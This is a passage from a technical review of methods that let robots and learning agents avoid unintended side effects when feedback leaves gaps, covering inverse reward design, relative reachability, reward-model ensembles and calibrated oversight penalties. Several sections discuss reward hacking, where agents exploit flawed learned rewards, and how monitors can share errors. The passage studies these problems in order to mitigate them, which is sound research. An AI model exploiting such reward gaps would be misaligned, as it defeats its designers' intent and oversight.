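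The second condition is more practical. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, learning from enough old tasks ensures that violations on new ones are low on average. The number of old tasks required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many. The average can still be low when a rare task has a serious violation.

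Good features can reduce the variety of tasks needed to learn a constraint. When Kim and colleagues restricted the constraint to a linear function of the robot's speed, one task was enough to recover the true speed limit, because the constraint could not represent an imaginary wall.

### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

Shah and colleagues propose using the state of a room when a robot arrives as evidence that can decide some cases before anyone gives feedback. People have usually been living in the room already, so its state is evidence of what they want. If a vase is unbroken in the middle of a busy room, somebody has probably been taking care not to break it.

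The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the vase was to survive by chance. Suppose half of the quick routes across the room go through the vase, and Alice has crossed five times. If she didn't care about the vase, the chance of it surviving is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent. If she did care, the chance is close to 100 percent, so an intact vase is about 32 times as likely if she cares.

The researchers' algorithm does this for every feature at once. It assigns a weight to each and assumes that Alice tended to choose actions with a higher weighted total. It then searches for the weights that make the present state most probable, taking into account all the ways she could have acted before the robot arrived. The robot adds these weights to the reward for its task.

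In the simulated room, the robot learned to avoid the vase. It also put a new battery in the train, because one battery was already missing and the train was still running. In another test, it had no instructions, but it found a basket of apples and began picking more.

Its failure case was a vase in a far corner. Alice's route never went near it, so it would have survived whether she cared or not:

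| Position of the vase | Chance it is intact if Alice doesn't care | Chance it is intact if she cares |
|---|---|---|
| In her way, after five trips | 3% | About 100% |
| Far from her route | 100% | 100% |

The algorithm gave the far vase a weight near zero, and the robot broke it on the way to its goal. This method therefore allows effects by default where the room provides no evidence about them. The failure occurred when the robot knew where Alice had started. If she could have started anywhere, the algorithm would also consider routes on which she might have broken the vase.

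In the battery test, the algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, because the two preferences explain the missing battery almost equally well. The mistake did no harm in that room, but a robot that used the same weights elsewhere might treat a drawer full of batteries as a problem.

These were small grids with hand-written features and known effects for every action. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to simulated robots with learned features. There were too many possible pasts to list, so they trained a model to generate plausible ones by working backwards from the present state. They tested the method on copying skills such as balancing, so their results are not evidence about side effects.

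They found they had to learn the features from other data first, because a single state contains too little information to identify which features matter. A flexible reward function could fit the state perfectly by rewarding only that exact state. The robot would then resist every change, which is the most extreme form of default-deny.

A room can also be in a state that nobody wants. In the researchers' example, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that took the mess as Bob's preference might leave it alone or even add to it.

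### Forbidding only what cannot be undone

Another compromise is to allow unfamiliar effects if someone can reverse them. A robot can move a chair back if the owner objects, but it can't restore a smashed vase. Wrongly allowing a reversible effect wastes some time and annoys the owner, whose complaint provides a new training label.

Krakovna and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called *relative reachability*. It penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the penalty is high even if nobody has mentioned vases.

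In Shah and colleagues' tests, an agent with this penalty avoided the far vase, even though the evidence from the room gave it no reason to. It also left the moving train alone. But it let the train run out of power, because using a battery is irreversible and the penalty applies to irreversible effects whether or not they are wanted. Cooking a meal or posting a letter would raise the same problem.

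The two methods failed on different tests, so combining them may be worthwhile. An agent could rely on evidence about preferences where the room provides some and fall back on reversibility where it doesn't. It would then infer from the missing battery that it may use another one, and it would still avoid breaking the far vase.

Zhang and colleagues' 2018 method can include a similar rule for individual features. A *revertible* feature may change during the task as long as it returns to its starting value by the end. For example, the robot may open a door on its way to the switch if it closes the door afterwards. This allows more plans than forbidding any change to the door, and in their example closing it takes only one extra step.

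Whether an effect counts as reversed depends on how the agent describes it. Nothing returns to exactly the same physical state, so a designer has to choose which differences matter. If the robot dirties a rug and washes it, a feature for dirt returns to its old value, although the rug is slightly more worn. Timing can also matter. Zhang and colleagues mention that a cat may escape through a door left open. If the robot opens the door and closes it a minute later, it satisfies the rule even if the cat got out in the meantime.

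## Planning for every penalty the evidence leaves open

Default-allow and default-deny both fix the penalty for unknown effects before the agent starts planning. The agent could instead keep every penalty that fits the evidence, score each plan by the penalty least favourable to it, and choose the plan with the best score. This *worst-case planning* needs a range of penalties that is wide where evidence is missing, so that the agent doesn't drive over the sheepskin, and narrow where evidence is plentiful, so that it doesn't avoid everything.

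*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives such a range from a designer's hand-written reward function. Most of the reasoning also applies when the evidence is labels or demonstrations.

### A written reward as evidence

In their example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt paths and lawns, so her reward favours speed and discourages driving on grass. The robot behaves well wherever she tests it, but then it comes to a place with lava. She never thought about lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it.

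This robot treats the written reward as a full statement of what the designer wants, whereas a robot using inverse reward design treats it only as evidence that she liked the resulting behaviour in the environment where she tested it. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a household version in which a company builds a warehouse of mock living rooms and its engineers adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. A robot that knows what was in the warehouse can work out which parts of the reward the engineers had a chance to get right.

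The reward of a path ξ is a weighted sum w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists how much of each feature the path contains, such as moves over grass, and w lists the weights. The probability that a designer writes the weights w̃ when she truly wants w* is

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · w* · φ̃)

M is the training environment, and φ̃ lists the average feature totals when the robot follows w̃ in M, so w* · φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour she got. β measures her skill. At zero she writes rewards at random, and at high values she nearly always writes one that leads to the best available behaviour. The sign ∝ means "proportional to".

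Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward w:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of w, before the robot sees the written reward. Z(w) is the sum, over every reward she could have written, of exp(β · w · φ) for the behaviour that reward would have produced in M. Dividing by Z(w) compares the behaviour she got with all the behaviours she could have got.

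Suppose the training yard has two routes to the target. The straight one takes 10 moves, four of them over grass, and the detour takes 14 moves over dirt. The designer could have written a reward that leads to either route, and hers led to the detour. Each move costs 1 point, β is 1, and the robot starts with three equally likely candidates for the true reward:

| Extra reward per cell | Straight route | Detour | Chance she writes the detour reward | Probability afterwards |
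|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −2, lava 0 | −18 | −14 | 98.2% | 49.5% |
| Grass −2, lava −100 | −18 | −14 | 98.2% | 49.5% |
| Grass 0, lava 0 | −10 | −14 | 1.8% | 0.9% |

The robot learns that the designer cares about grass but learns nothing about lava, because neither route contains any. The weight on lava is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), so its probabilities stay the same as in the prior, even after more tests in the same yard.

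The rule also discards information that the designer supplied on purpose. If she had foreseen lava and written −100 for it, the robot would have behaved the same way in a yard without lava as if she had written 0, so it would draw the same conclusions. The −100 could change those conclusions only if the yard contained lava.

### What carries over to labels and demonstrations

Calculating Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of those rewards. The other sums over all possible paths instead, which gives a standard formula for learning from demonstrations. In effect, the robot learns as if it had watched β demonstrations with the feature totals φ̃, where β is higher for a more skilled designer.

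Real demonstrations therefore leave the same gaps. If nobody could have crossed lava in the demonstrations, any weight on lava fits them. Approval labels differ a little because a person can label a bad action directly, whereas written rewards and demonstrations mainly show what is best. But approval labels can also leave open the weights for surfaces that nobody labelled. In all these cases, the robot has a set of penalties that fit the evidence, and it can plan with that set in the same way.

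### Planning with three sampled penalties

The set is usually too large to check in full, so the robot draws a sample of weight vectors from it. Suppose the straight route now takes 10 moves and crosses one cell of sheepskin and one of marble, both new to the robot. The detour takes 18 moves over boards. Each move costs 1 point, and the robot has drawn three samples:

| Sample | Sheepskin | Marble | Straight route | Detour |
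|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 0 | −20 | −18 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −18 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −18 |

The straight route is worth −16.7 on average, so a robot that maximizes the average takes it. Averaging over the samples amounts to planning with one average penalty, so the spread of the samples doesn't affect the robot's choice. A robot that prepares for the worst sample takes the detour, because in that sample the straight route is worth −20 and the detour −18.

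There is a choice about when to take the minimum. The calculation above takes it once for the whole path:

choose the path ξ that maximizes min over w of w · φ(ξ)

The robot could instead take the minimum separately at each step and add up the results. It would then use sample 1 on the sheepskin and sample 2 on the marble, which makes the straight route worth −30. Both methods choose the detour when it takes 18 moves. If it took 25, the whole-path method would choose the straight route, but the step-by-step method would still choose the detour.

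Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two methods before their main experiment and found the step-by-step minimum much more robust. They think this is because they used a limited number of samples. The step-by-step method can penalize both sheepskin and marble when different samples give them low values, but the whole-path method needs a single sample that gives both low values. If each new surface is bad in a third of the possible weight vectors, independently, two surfaces are both bad in one of nine vectors, and five are all bad in one of 243. A robot that uses the whole-path method with few samples can therefore underestimate a route's risk because the route crosses many unfamiliar surfaces.

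The step-by-step method is also easier to compute, because it gives each state a single pessimistic reward that an ordinary planner can use. The whole-path version needs a linear program.

But the step-by-step method can also plan for a combination of weights that the evidence rules out. In the earlier example of the blue vase, the weights for "blue" and "fragile" had to add up to 10, so a robot that knocks over a blue cushion and a clear vase incurs a total penalty of 10 under every pair of weights that fits. The method gives a total of 20, because it puts the full weight of 10 on "blue" for the cushion and on "fragile" for the vase.

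"Worst case" here means the worst of the samples, so drawing more samples to make the estimate more accurate also makes the robot more pessimistic. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the lowest sampled value falls around a low percentile of the possible values. On average, it is near the 9th percentile with 10 samples and near the 1st with 100.

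### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. In the test maps, 5 percent of the cells were lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava and compared it with the share for a robot that took the written reward literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. The researchers drew the written reward at random, so its weight on lava was arbitrary. The robot using inverse reward design treated that weight as unknown and avoided the lava much more reliably than the robot that took the written reward literally.

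Another version gave the robot two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but in the test, the first read lava as a target and the second read it as grass. The written reward used only the first sensor, so the literal robot might head for the lava if it was closer than the real target. Because the sensors agreed in training, a reward based on either one would explain the designer's choice equally well. If a target is worth 1 point and grass −0.2, the lava cell is worth 1 using the first sensor and −0.2 using the second, so its worst case is −0.2 or lower. The cautious robot went to the real target, which is worth 1 using either sensor.

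The robot can't tell which of the two coinciding features is spurious, but it can look for a plan that is acceptable whichever one it is. It found one here because the map had a target on which both sensors agreed.

The first two versions supplied indicators, and the first included one for lava. The third version replaced them with 50 numbers per cell, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer forgot that lava might exist, so she collected 1,000 examples of only the other terrain types. She then fitted a linear function to give 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. This function returns an arbitrary value for lava.

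The robot still avoided the lava nearly as well as when it had the indicators. The three types of terrain mainly constrain the 50 weights along the directions in which those types differ. Lava differs from all three in other directions, where the possible weights vary widely, so some samples gave it a very low value. This is the most encouraging result because the robot could detect from the raw numbers that its reward for these cells was uncertain, without being told that lava was a separate category.

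The method did much worse when the designer based the reward on the output of a classifier that sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it had to assign each lava cell to one of these three. On a map with several lava cells, there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as a target, and the literal robot would then be rewarded for driving there. The inference was also harder, because the robot had to fit a linear function of the 50 numbers to training behaviour that depended on the classifier's output, which isn't linear in them. It had to find weights that fitted and also work out how far they could vary.

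Many household robots would be in this position, because designers often attach penalties to the output of an object detector. As with whitelists, one recognition mistake can then make a cautious rule fail. Giving the penalty access to the raw measurements seems safer, even if the penalty then needs more data.

These experiments all used small simulated maps and an invented designer. An anonymous reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) called the problems toy examples and wanted a realistic task with a reward from a real person. The experiments also measured only whether the robot touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have got a perfect score.

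### The choice of a zero point

Worst-case planning has a technical problem that ordinary planning doesn't have. Suppose a robot has to push a box over either cork or slate, both unfamiliar, and has drawn two samples. In sample A, cork is 5 points better than slate. In sample B, it is 1 point worse. The answer depends on which surface counts as zero:

| Zero point | Surface | Sample A | Sample B | Worst case |
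|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate | Cork | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Slate | Slate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cork | Cork | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cork | Slate | −5 | 1 | −5 |

The robot chooses whichever surface, slate or cork, is set as zero, even though the floors and the owner's wishes stay the same. The choice of zero could come from how someone calibrated the floor sensor, for example by subtracting the reading for slate from every measurement. A surface whose features are all zero gets a reward of zero under any weights, so its reward looks certain. The robot then picks the other surface only if that surface has a higher reward under every sample. A robot that maximizes the average reward isn't affected, because the shift adds the same amount to both options.

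The evidence can't determine where zero should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting all the training features by a constant leaves the probabilities of the weights unchanged, because the shift multiplies the numerator and Z(w) in the formula by the same factor, which cancels. Each sampled weight vector therefore contains reliable information about which options are better than others, but not about their absolute level. Hadfield-Menell later added that differences in absolute level would cancel out with perfect inference, but often don't with a limited number of samples.

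The remedy is to subtract a reference value from each sample before taking the minimum. The researchers tried three:

- *The starting state.* Staying put is worth zero in every sample, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain.
- *The average features from training.* The robot tends to look for a path like those it took in training.
- *The other available paths.* Each sample scores a path by how well it compares with the alternatives under the same weights.

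The training average worked best in Lavaland. The researchers say this is because the test maps were much like the training maps apart from the lava, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of path. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation. A house where every floor is new would have no such path.

The worst-case method therefore still has a default, which the designer has to choose deliberately. If the starting state is the reference, this default is close to "when in doubt, do nothing".

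### Asking about the weights that stay open

A robot that prepares for the worst also avoids good things it hasn't seen before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would treat like lava. They expected the most useful next step to be asking the designer about the rewards that were still uncertain.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) builds a method around such questions. In its example, a woman programs an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant buys the right ticket, a nonstop flight for $7, but doesn't notice that she has left overnight flights out of the reward. The next time, the assistant buys a cheap overnight flight. Inverse reward design alone can't correct this omission, because it can infer from her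 reward only that the $7 ticket was the best one on offer.

The active method asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead the assistant to an overnight flight for $6, the other to a daytime flight for $8. She wouldn't want either ticket, but she prefers the second, so the assistant learns that she will pay extra to avoid flying overnight. Comparisons between inferior options can reveal much more than the best option alone, since any of four reward functions could be the best, but there are 24 ways to rank all four.

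The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is high when the program can't predict the person's answer. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if her preferences were known, for instance because the options are so similar that she would pick at random. A good question is therefore one whose answer depends on the preferences that are still unknown.

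Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choosing among 100 flights and on a 10 by 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. They asked a simulated person, who occasionally made mistakes, up to 20 questions in one training environment and then measured regret in 100 new ones. After as few as five answers, even small questions picked at random led to better results than repeated use of the original method, and well-chosen questions did better still.

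The lava problem remained because the person compares rewards by the behaviour they produce in the training environment. If that environment contains no lava, two rewards that differ only on lava produce the same behaviour. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing the training environments as well. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) developed that idea. The program proposes new environments that it expects to narrow down the true reward most, and the designer writes a reward for each. It could propose a room with a sheepskin if sheepskins are among the things it can put in a room.

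### Batches of environments met in use

A robot in use encounters new environments that nobody had to design. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, proposed storing these in batches. Once a batch is full, the program selects a set of reward functions, and for each environment a person picks the function that leads to the best behaviour. The answers update the probabilities over reward functions, which the robot carries into the next batch. The robot plans cautiously until it has learned enough.

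In tests on 12 by 12 grids, a robot that asked about a single environment came close to the best possible performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the true reward. When it asked about batches of environments, it identified the true reward after 10 to 30 answers. The fastest version asked one question about ten environments, which supports the view that variety helps more than extra questions about the same environment. The person still has to answer separately for each environment. When Liampas tried a single answer for the whole batch, the probabilities did not settle on one reward function.

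Another test was more like the lava problem, because some features were absent from the first batch and each of the six batches introduced a few more. The robot reached the best possible performance after about 40 answers, only slightly more than it needed when all the features were present from the start.

That result may be better than the method would achieve with a real owner. Each batch involved ten answers, so 40 answers cover only four of the six batches, and the remaining features had not yet appeared. A likely reason for the result is that the program was choosing from a finite list of complete reward functions. Once it has used the familiar features to identify the right entry, it also has the weights for the unfamiliar ones. A real owner's opinion of sheepskins isn't on any such list, so the robot would have to wait until it met a sheepskin and someone answered a question about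 it.

Liampas also compared two ways of being cautious. One takes the minimum reward at each step over 10 or 100 samples. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward, and it gave the best balance of reward and certainty when the multiple was 1. In the test with new features, this almost halved the variance of the rewards the robot could expect while it was still very uncertain.

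Penalizing variance can, however, make a robot choose an option that is certain to be worse. Suppose an unfamiliar mat has an equal chance of a penalty of 0 or 10. The average reward is −5 and the variance is 25, so the mat scores −30. A rug with a certain penalty of 20 scores −20, so the robot drives over the rug, even though the mat's penalty could be at most 10. A robot that compares minimum rewards would choose the mat. Liampas warns that an agent with a high enough variance penalty might prefer an action that is certainly harmful. In a milder form of the problem, which he calls "blindness to success", the robot ignores its goal and stays where it has no uncertainty. In some of his grids, the cautious robots stayed close to their starting point.

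### When the right penalty isn't among the candidates

Worst-case planning protects the agent only against the penalties it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used linear rewards and note that these would fail if the robot described terrain by its colour, as amounts of red, green and blue. In their maps, lava is red, grass is green and targets are yellow, which is red plus green. A weighted sum of the colours must therefore value a target at the value of lava plus the value of grass. If lava is worth −10 and grass −0.2, a target would be worth −10.2. None of the candidate rewards would lead the robot to seek targets and avoid lava, so planning for the worst of them does not help.

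Mindermann and colleagues measured a problem of this kind by giving the simulated person a true reward in which features interacted. For example, dirt on the wheels might matter only on a soft floor. A program that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features became confident about the weights after a series of questions, yet its regret in new environments stayed high. A program that allowed for interactions did well, even though the reward functions in its questions were still weighted sums. An agent can therefore become certain because it considers too few candidate rewards rather than because it has enough evidence, and it will then neither plan cautiously nor ask questions.

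The model of the designer can also be wrong. The formula assumes that her mistakes are random and that she rarely makes large ones. If she consistently misjudges something in the training environment, the robot will treat the mistake as a preference and narrow the range around it.

### Training against a set of rewards

Lavaland was small enough for a program to solve the planning problem repeatedly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adapts the same idea to agents that learn by training. It trains an agent against a set of plausible rewards instead of a single one. The set contains the rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one, so the method doesn't need a model of how a designer writes rewards. Which rewards belong to the set depends on where the correlation is measured. In rooms without sheepskins, a reward that punishes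 driving over them correlates perfectly with one that ignores them, so the set would include both and the agent would have to prepare for either.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) takes a less pessimistic approach. It defines the error of a learned reward as the difference between the learned and true value of an action, and weakens training updates where this error is likely to be large. The agent doesn't know the true value, so it needs another sign that its reward is unreliable, such as disagreement among several networks trained on the same feedback.

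## Measuring a learned model's uncertainty in new environments

A neural network that has learned a penalty function outputs a single penalty for each surface, even if people never judged that surface. The agent also needs an estimate of how uncertain that penalty is in order to plan cautiously or know when to call a person.

### Disagreement among several networks

The most common method is to train an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn from the same feedback but start from different random weights. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer where there are labels. Elsewhere, their answers depend more on their starting weights, so they tend to differ. Designers can increase the differences by training each network on its own random resample of the labels.

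*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate uncertainty in learned rewards, uses the mean of the networks' answers as the prediction and their standard deviation, or spread, as the uncertainty. It then builds a range that extends a chosen multiple β of the spread to either side of the mean. For a penalty, the cautious choice is the upper end:

cautious penalty = mean + β · spread

Suppose five networks have learned from labels for rugs, boards and ceramic tiles, and β is 2:

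| Surface | Five predicted penalties | Mean | Spread | Cautious penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug (labelled) | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 10.0 | 0.16 | 10.3 |
| Sheepskin (new) | 0, 2, 4, 5, 9 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| Limestone (new) | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

If crossing the sheepskin saves six moves at 1 point each, a robot that uses the mean penalty crosses it, while one that uses the cautious penalty goes around.

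The limestone looks like the sealed tiles that people approved, but dirt stains it permanently, so suppose its true penalty is 10. All five networks make the same mistake, and β would have to be about 140 to correct it. The limestone violates an explicit assumption of *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, that a function of the measured uncertainty bounds the error in a learned reward.

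Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each model's error into a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If these parts are independent and there are J models, then

variance of the mean's error = Var(shared) + Var(own) / J

expected disagreement = Var(own) · (J − 1) / J

Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the models' predictions from their mean, so it leaves out any error the models share. If the shared error has a variance of 4 and each network's own error has a variance of 1, the mean of five networks has an error variance of 4.2, but their disagreement is only 0.8. Fifty networks would reduce the error variance only to 4.02. Averaging the five reduces error variance as much as averaging about 1.2 networks with independent errors.

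Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If the limestone's true penalty were 0.1 instead of 10, the same five scores would be almost perfect. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside information, such as a person's judgement about limestone.

### How different the networks need to be

Much of the evidence about ensembles comes from reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. These models score text rather than side effects, but they also have to extrapolate from limited feedback.

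Networks trained on comparisons can give scores that differ by a constant, which looks like disagreement but doesn't change any ranking. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) tested this with ten reward models trained on the same data. The gaps between their scores varied from answer to answer, so a constant shift couldn't explain them.

Models in an ensemble can disagree on some answers but agree on others where they are all wrong. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, the general training that comes before human feedback. The separately pretrained ensembles generalized better, but their members still all agreed on many of the bad answers that earned high scores.

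A robot's designers could easily build an ensemble with little diversity. To save computing power, they might train five small penalty networks on the output of one vision network. If the vision network describes limestone and ceramic tiles almost identically, all five penalties will be nearly the same too. *RewardUQ* found that the underlying model's size and prior training affected results most, and that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices.

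Ensembles work better when their networks make different mistakes. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that, in a small simulated environment, single networks gave spuriously high rewards to some states outside the training data, and new agents trained on those rewards failed. Averaging the rewards from five networks eliminated the failures, because when one network overrated a state, the others usually lowered the average.

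*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that subtracting a variance from a reward helps only if the variance tracks real epistemic uncertainty. Standard training on comparisons makes such a variance harder to learn because it records a 51 percent preference and a 99 percent preference as the same label. The paper recommends that the labels include people's stated confidence.

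### Dropout and distance from the training data

Training several large networks takes a lot of computation. *Dropout* randomly switches off some of a single network's units at each step of training. If designers leave it on after training, the network gives a slightly different answer each time, and the variation provides an estimate of uncertainty. *When to ASK* (2026) describes this as an implicit ensemble that needs no extra parameters. The ensemble's members share most of their weights, though, so they probably make more of the same errors than separately trained networks do.

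Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use dropout to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Each version of the network predicts the probability that a route is permitted. The measure has the same form as the information gain for choosing questions, with an entropy H of 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty:

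epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose four versions all predict 50 percent. Both terms equal 1 bit, so the result is 0. The predictions match but are uncertain, perhaps because people's opinions are split. If two versions instead predict 99 percent and two predict 1 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but each prediction is nearly certain. The result is then 0.92 bits, which suggests that more evidence could settle the question.

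Another approach measures how far a new input lies from the training data. *When to ASK* mentions one such measure, the density of training examples in a network's feature space. A related method, the *Laplace approximation*, fits a bell curve to the plausible values of the network's weights, often treating only those in the last layer as uncertain.

Suppose the model's last layer is linear and has two features, "soft" and "porous", and each weight starts with a variance of 1. The robot gets 99 labels, each with a noise variance of 1, for surfaces that are soft but not porous. The variance of the "soft" weight falls to 1/100, and that of the "porous" weight stays at 1. The predicted penalty then has a standard deviation of 0.1 for another surface that is soft but not porous, and 1 for limestone, which is hard and porous.

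The limestone would therefore stand out, but only because the network has a feature for porosity. Distance can also cause false alarms. A rug in an unusual colour may lie far from the training data even though its relevant properties are familiar.

### Tests in unfamiliar grids and game levels

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of ensembles as a safety measure. The agents moved through 5-by-5 grids, each with one lava cell and one goal. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and touching the lava subtracted 1 point and ended the run. In the harder version, the agent initially saw only nearby cells and had to explore to find the goal.

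The agents trained on a limited number of grids and then had one attempt at each new one. A single network still ran into lava on some of the new grids after training on 1,000 others. The researchers tried two main remedies:

- *An ensemble.* Nine separately trained networks estimated the value of each action, and the agent chose the action with the highest average.
- *A danger classifier.* Another network learned from recorded steps to predict which actions led straight into lava. If the agent's preferred action looked too dangerous, the agent tried the next best, and the run ended if none was acceptable.

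Averaging nine networks and using a classifier both reduced catastrophes substantially. In one example, a network acting alone would have walked into the lava, while the average of the nine avoided it. But with more than 100 training grids, agents that used the classifier solved fewer new grids than the single network did, possibly because of false alarms.

The researchers then moved to a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. They trained five agents for each training set size: 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Combining the five barely reduced catastrophes compared with a single agent, and dropout did worse than the single agent. Kenton and colleagues suspect the delay between action and harm is responsible. In the grid, the harmful action comes one step before the catastrophe, but in CoinRun the agent may jump several steps before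 it lands in the lava, and it can't turn back in mid-air.

The spread of the five agents' value estimates still helped predict catastrophes. The researchers combined it with the mean estimate into a warning score, which they tested on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on 10 levels, including the spread clearly improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, and less for agents trained on more levels. A warning one step ahead may come too late if the agent has already jumped.

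All these agents had encountered lava in training. The test environments changed only the layout, not the rewards or the effects of actions, so the experiments tested whether an agent could recognize a known danger in a new place. The networks estimated the value of the whole task, so their disagreement could reflect uncertainty about how to reach the coin as well as about the lava.

### Constraints with a chosen level of confidence

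Two methods from 2024 account for uncertainty in constraints inferred from experts. Xu and Liu handle randomness and lack of evidence separately. For randomness, they limit the average cost of the worst outcomes rather than of all outcomes. If a route has a 10 percent chance of a cost of 10 and otherwise costs nothing, its average cost is 1, but the average over the worst quarter of outcomes is 4. A limit of 2 on the overall average would permit the route, while the same limit on the worst-quarter average would forbid it.

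To make up for limited evidence, one method trains a second model to generate new routes that resemble the recorded ones. It labels routes based on the expert's behaviour as permitted and routes based on the agent's earlier attempts as forbidden. The constraint network learns from these generated routes as well as the recorded ones. In a grid test, adding the generated routes removed some constraints that an older method had inferred for places only because the expert hadn't visited them.

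Xu and Liu tested the method in three grids where a random action replaced the agent's own on 1 percent of steps. It violated the true constraints in 13, 9 and 34 percent of runs, compared with 53, 33 and 63 percent for Anwar and colleagues' method. Xu and Liu's method also did well on simulated robots and a highway driving task. The tests varied how unpredictable the movements were but introduced no new kinds of object.

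The method may not help with a new object. Its training objective favours agreement among the dropout versions on unfamiliar routes, and a model, not people, labels the extra routes. If no demonstration involved limestone, the generated routes provide no evidence about whether it stains, but training could still make the versions agree about it.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the designer choose how confident to be that the constraint is strict enough. The method estimates the share of people who would judge a route safe, and represents uncertainty about that share with a Beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 to 1 that narrows as evidence accumulates. It then uses a value low enough that the true share exceeds it with the chosen confidence, rather than the average.

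In the simplest case, where the evidence is a number of comparable safe demonstrations n, that value is (1 − confidence)^(1/(n + 1)):

| Comparable demonstrations | Share at 50% confidence | Share at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A route unlike any demonstration gets a low value and is likely to violate the constraint, especially at high confidence. More demonstrations relax the constraint, and Liu and colleagues note in their survey that a designer can use this to decide when to stop collecting more.

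However, the method weights each demonstration instead of simply counting it, using a neural network that compares the demonstration with the new route. If the network treats limestone as tile, every demonstration on tile counts as evidence that limestone is safe, and the method becomes confident without good reason.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two driving tasks. At 70 percent confidence, violations fell below 30 percent for every robot except one, which had to balance a pole and earned the most reward close to the forbidden area. On a walking robot, raising the confidence from 30 to 90 percent reduced both violations and reward. At 80 percent confidence, violations on that robot stayed below 20 percent with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and reward increased with the number of demonstrations.

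These rates are encouraging, but confidence in a constraint isn't the same as a violation rate. If there is a 30 percent chance that the learned constraint is too loose, the robot may violate the true constraint on every run if it is too loose and on none if it isn't. The tests also used the environments in which the robots had trained. The researchers say their method can't guarantee that a policy never violates the true constraint.

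### Adjusting caution after each harm

All the methods so far set the level of caution before the agent acts. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it during use. They need a baseline action a₀ that is always available and harmless, such as waiting, and a set of scoring functions called overseers. The penalty for an action a in state s is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's:

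Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i, which could be a learned penalty or another model. The agent chooses the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its estimate of how useful the action is. After each step, the method changes the weight λ:

new λ = λ + η · (harm − α)

Harm is 1 if the step was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, α is the harm rate the designer accepts, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each harmful step raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless steps cancel one harmful step, so λ stays level when 5 percent of steps are harmful, which matches α.

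Overman and Bayati prove that after T steps

harm rate ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ₀) / η + 1) / T

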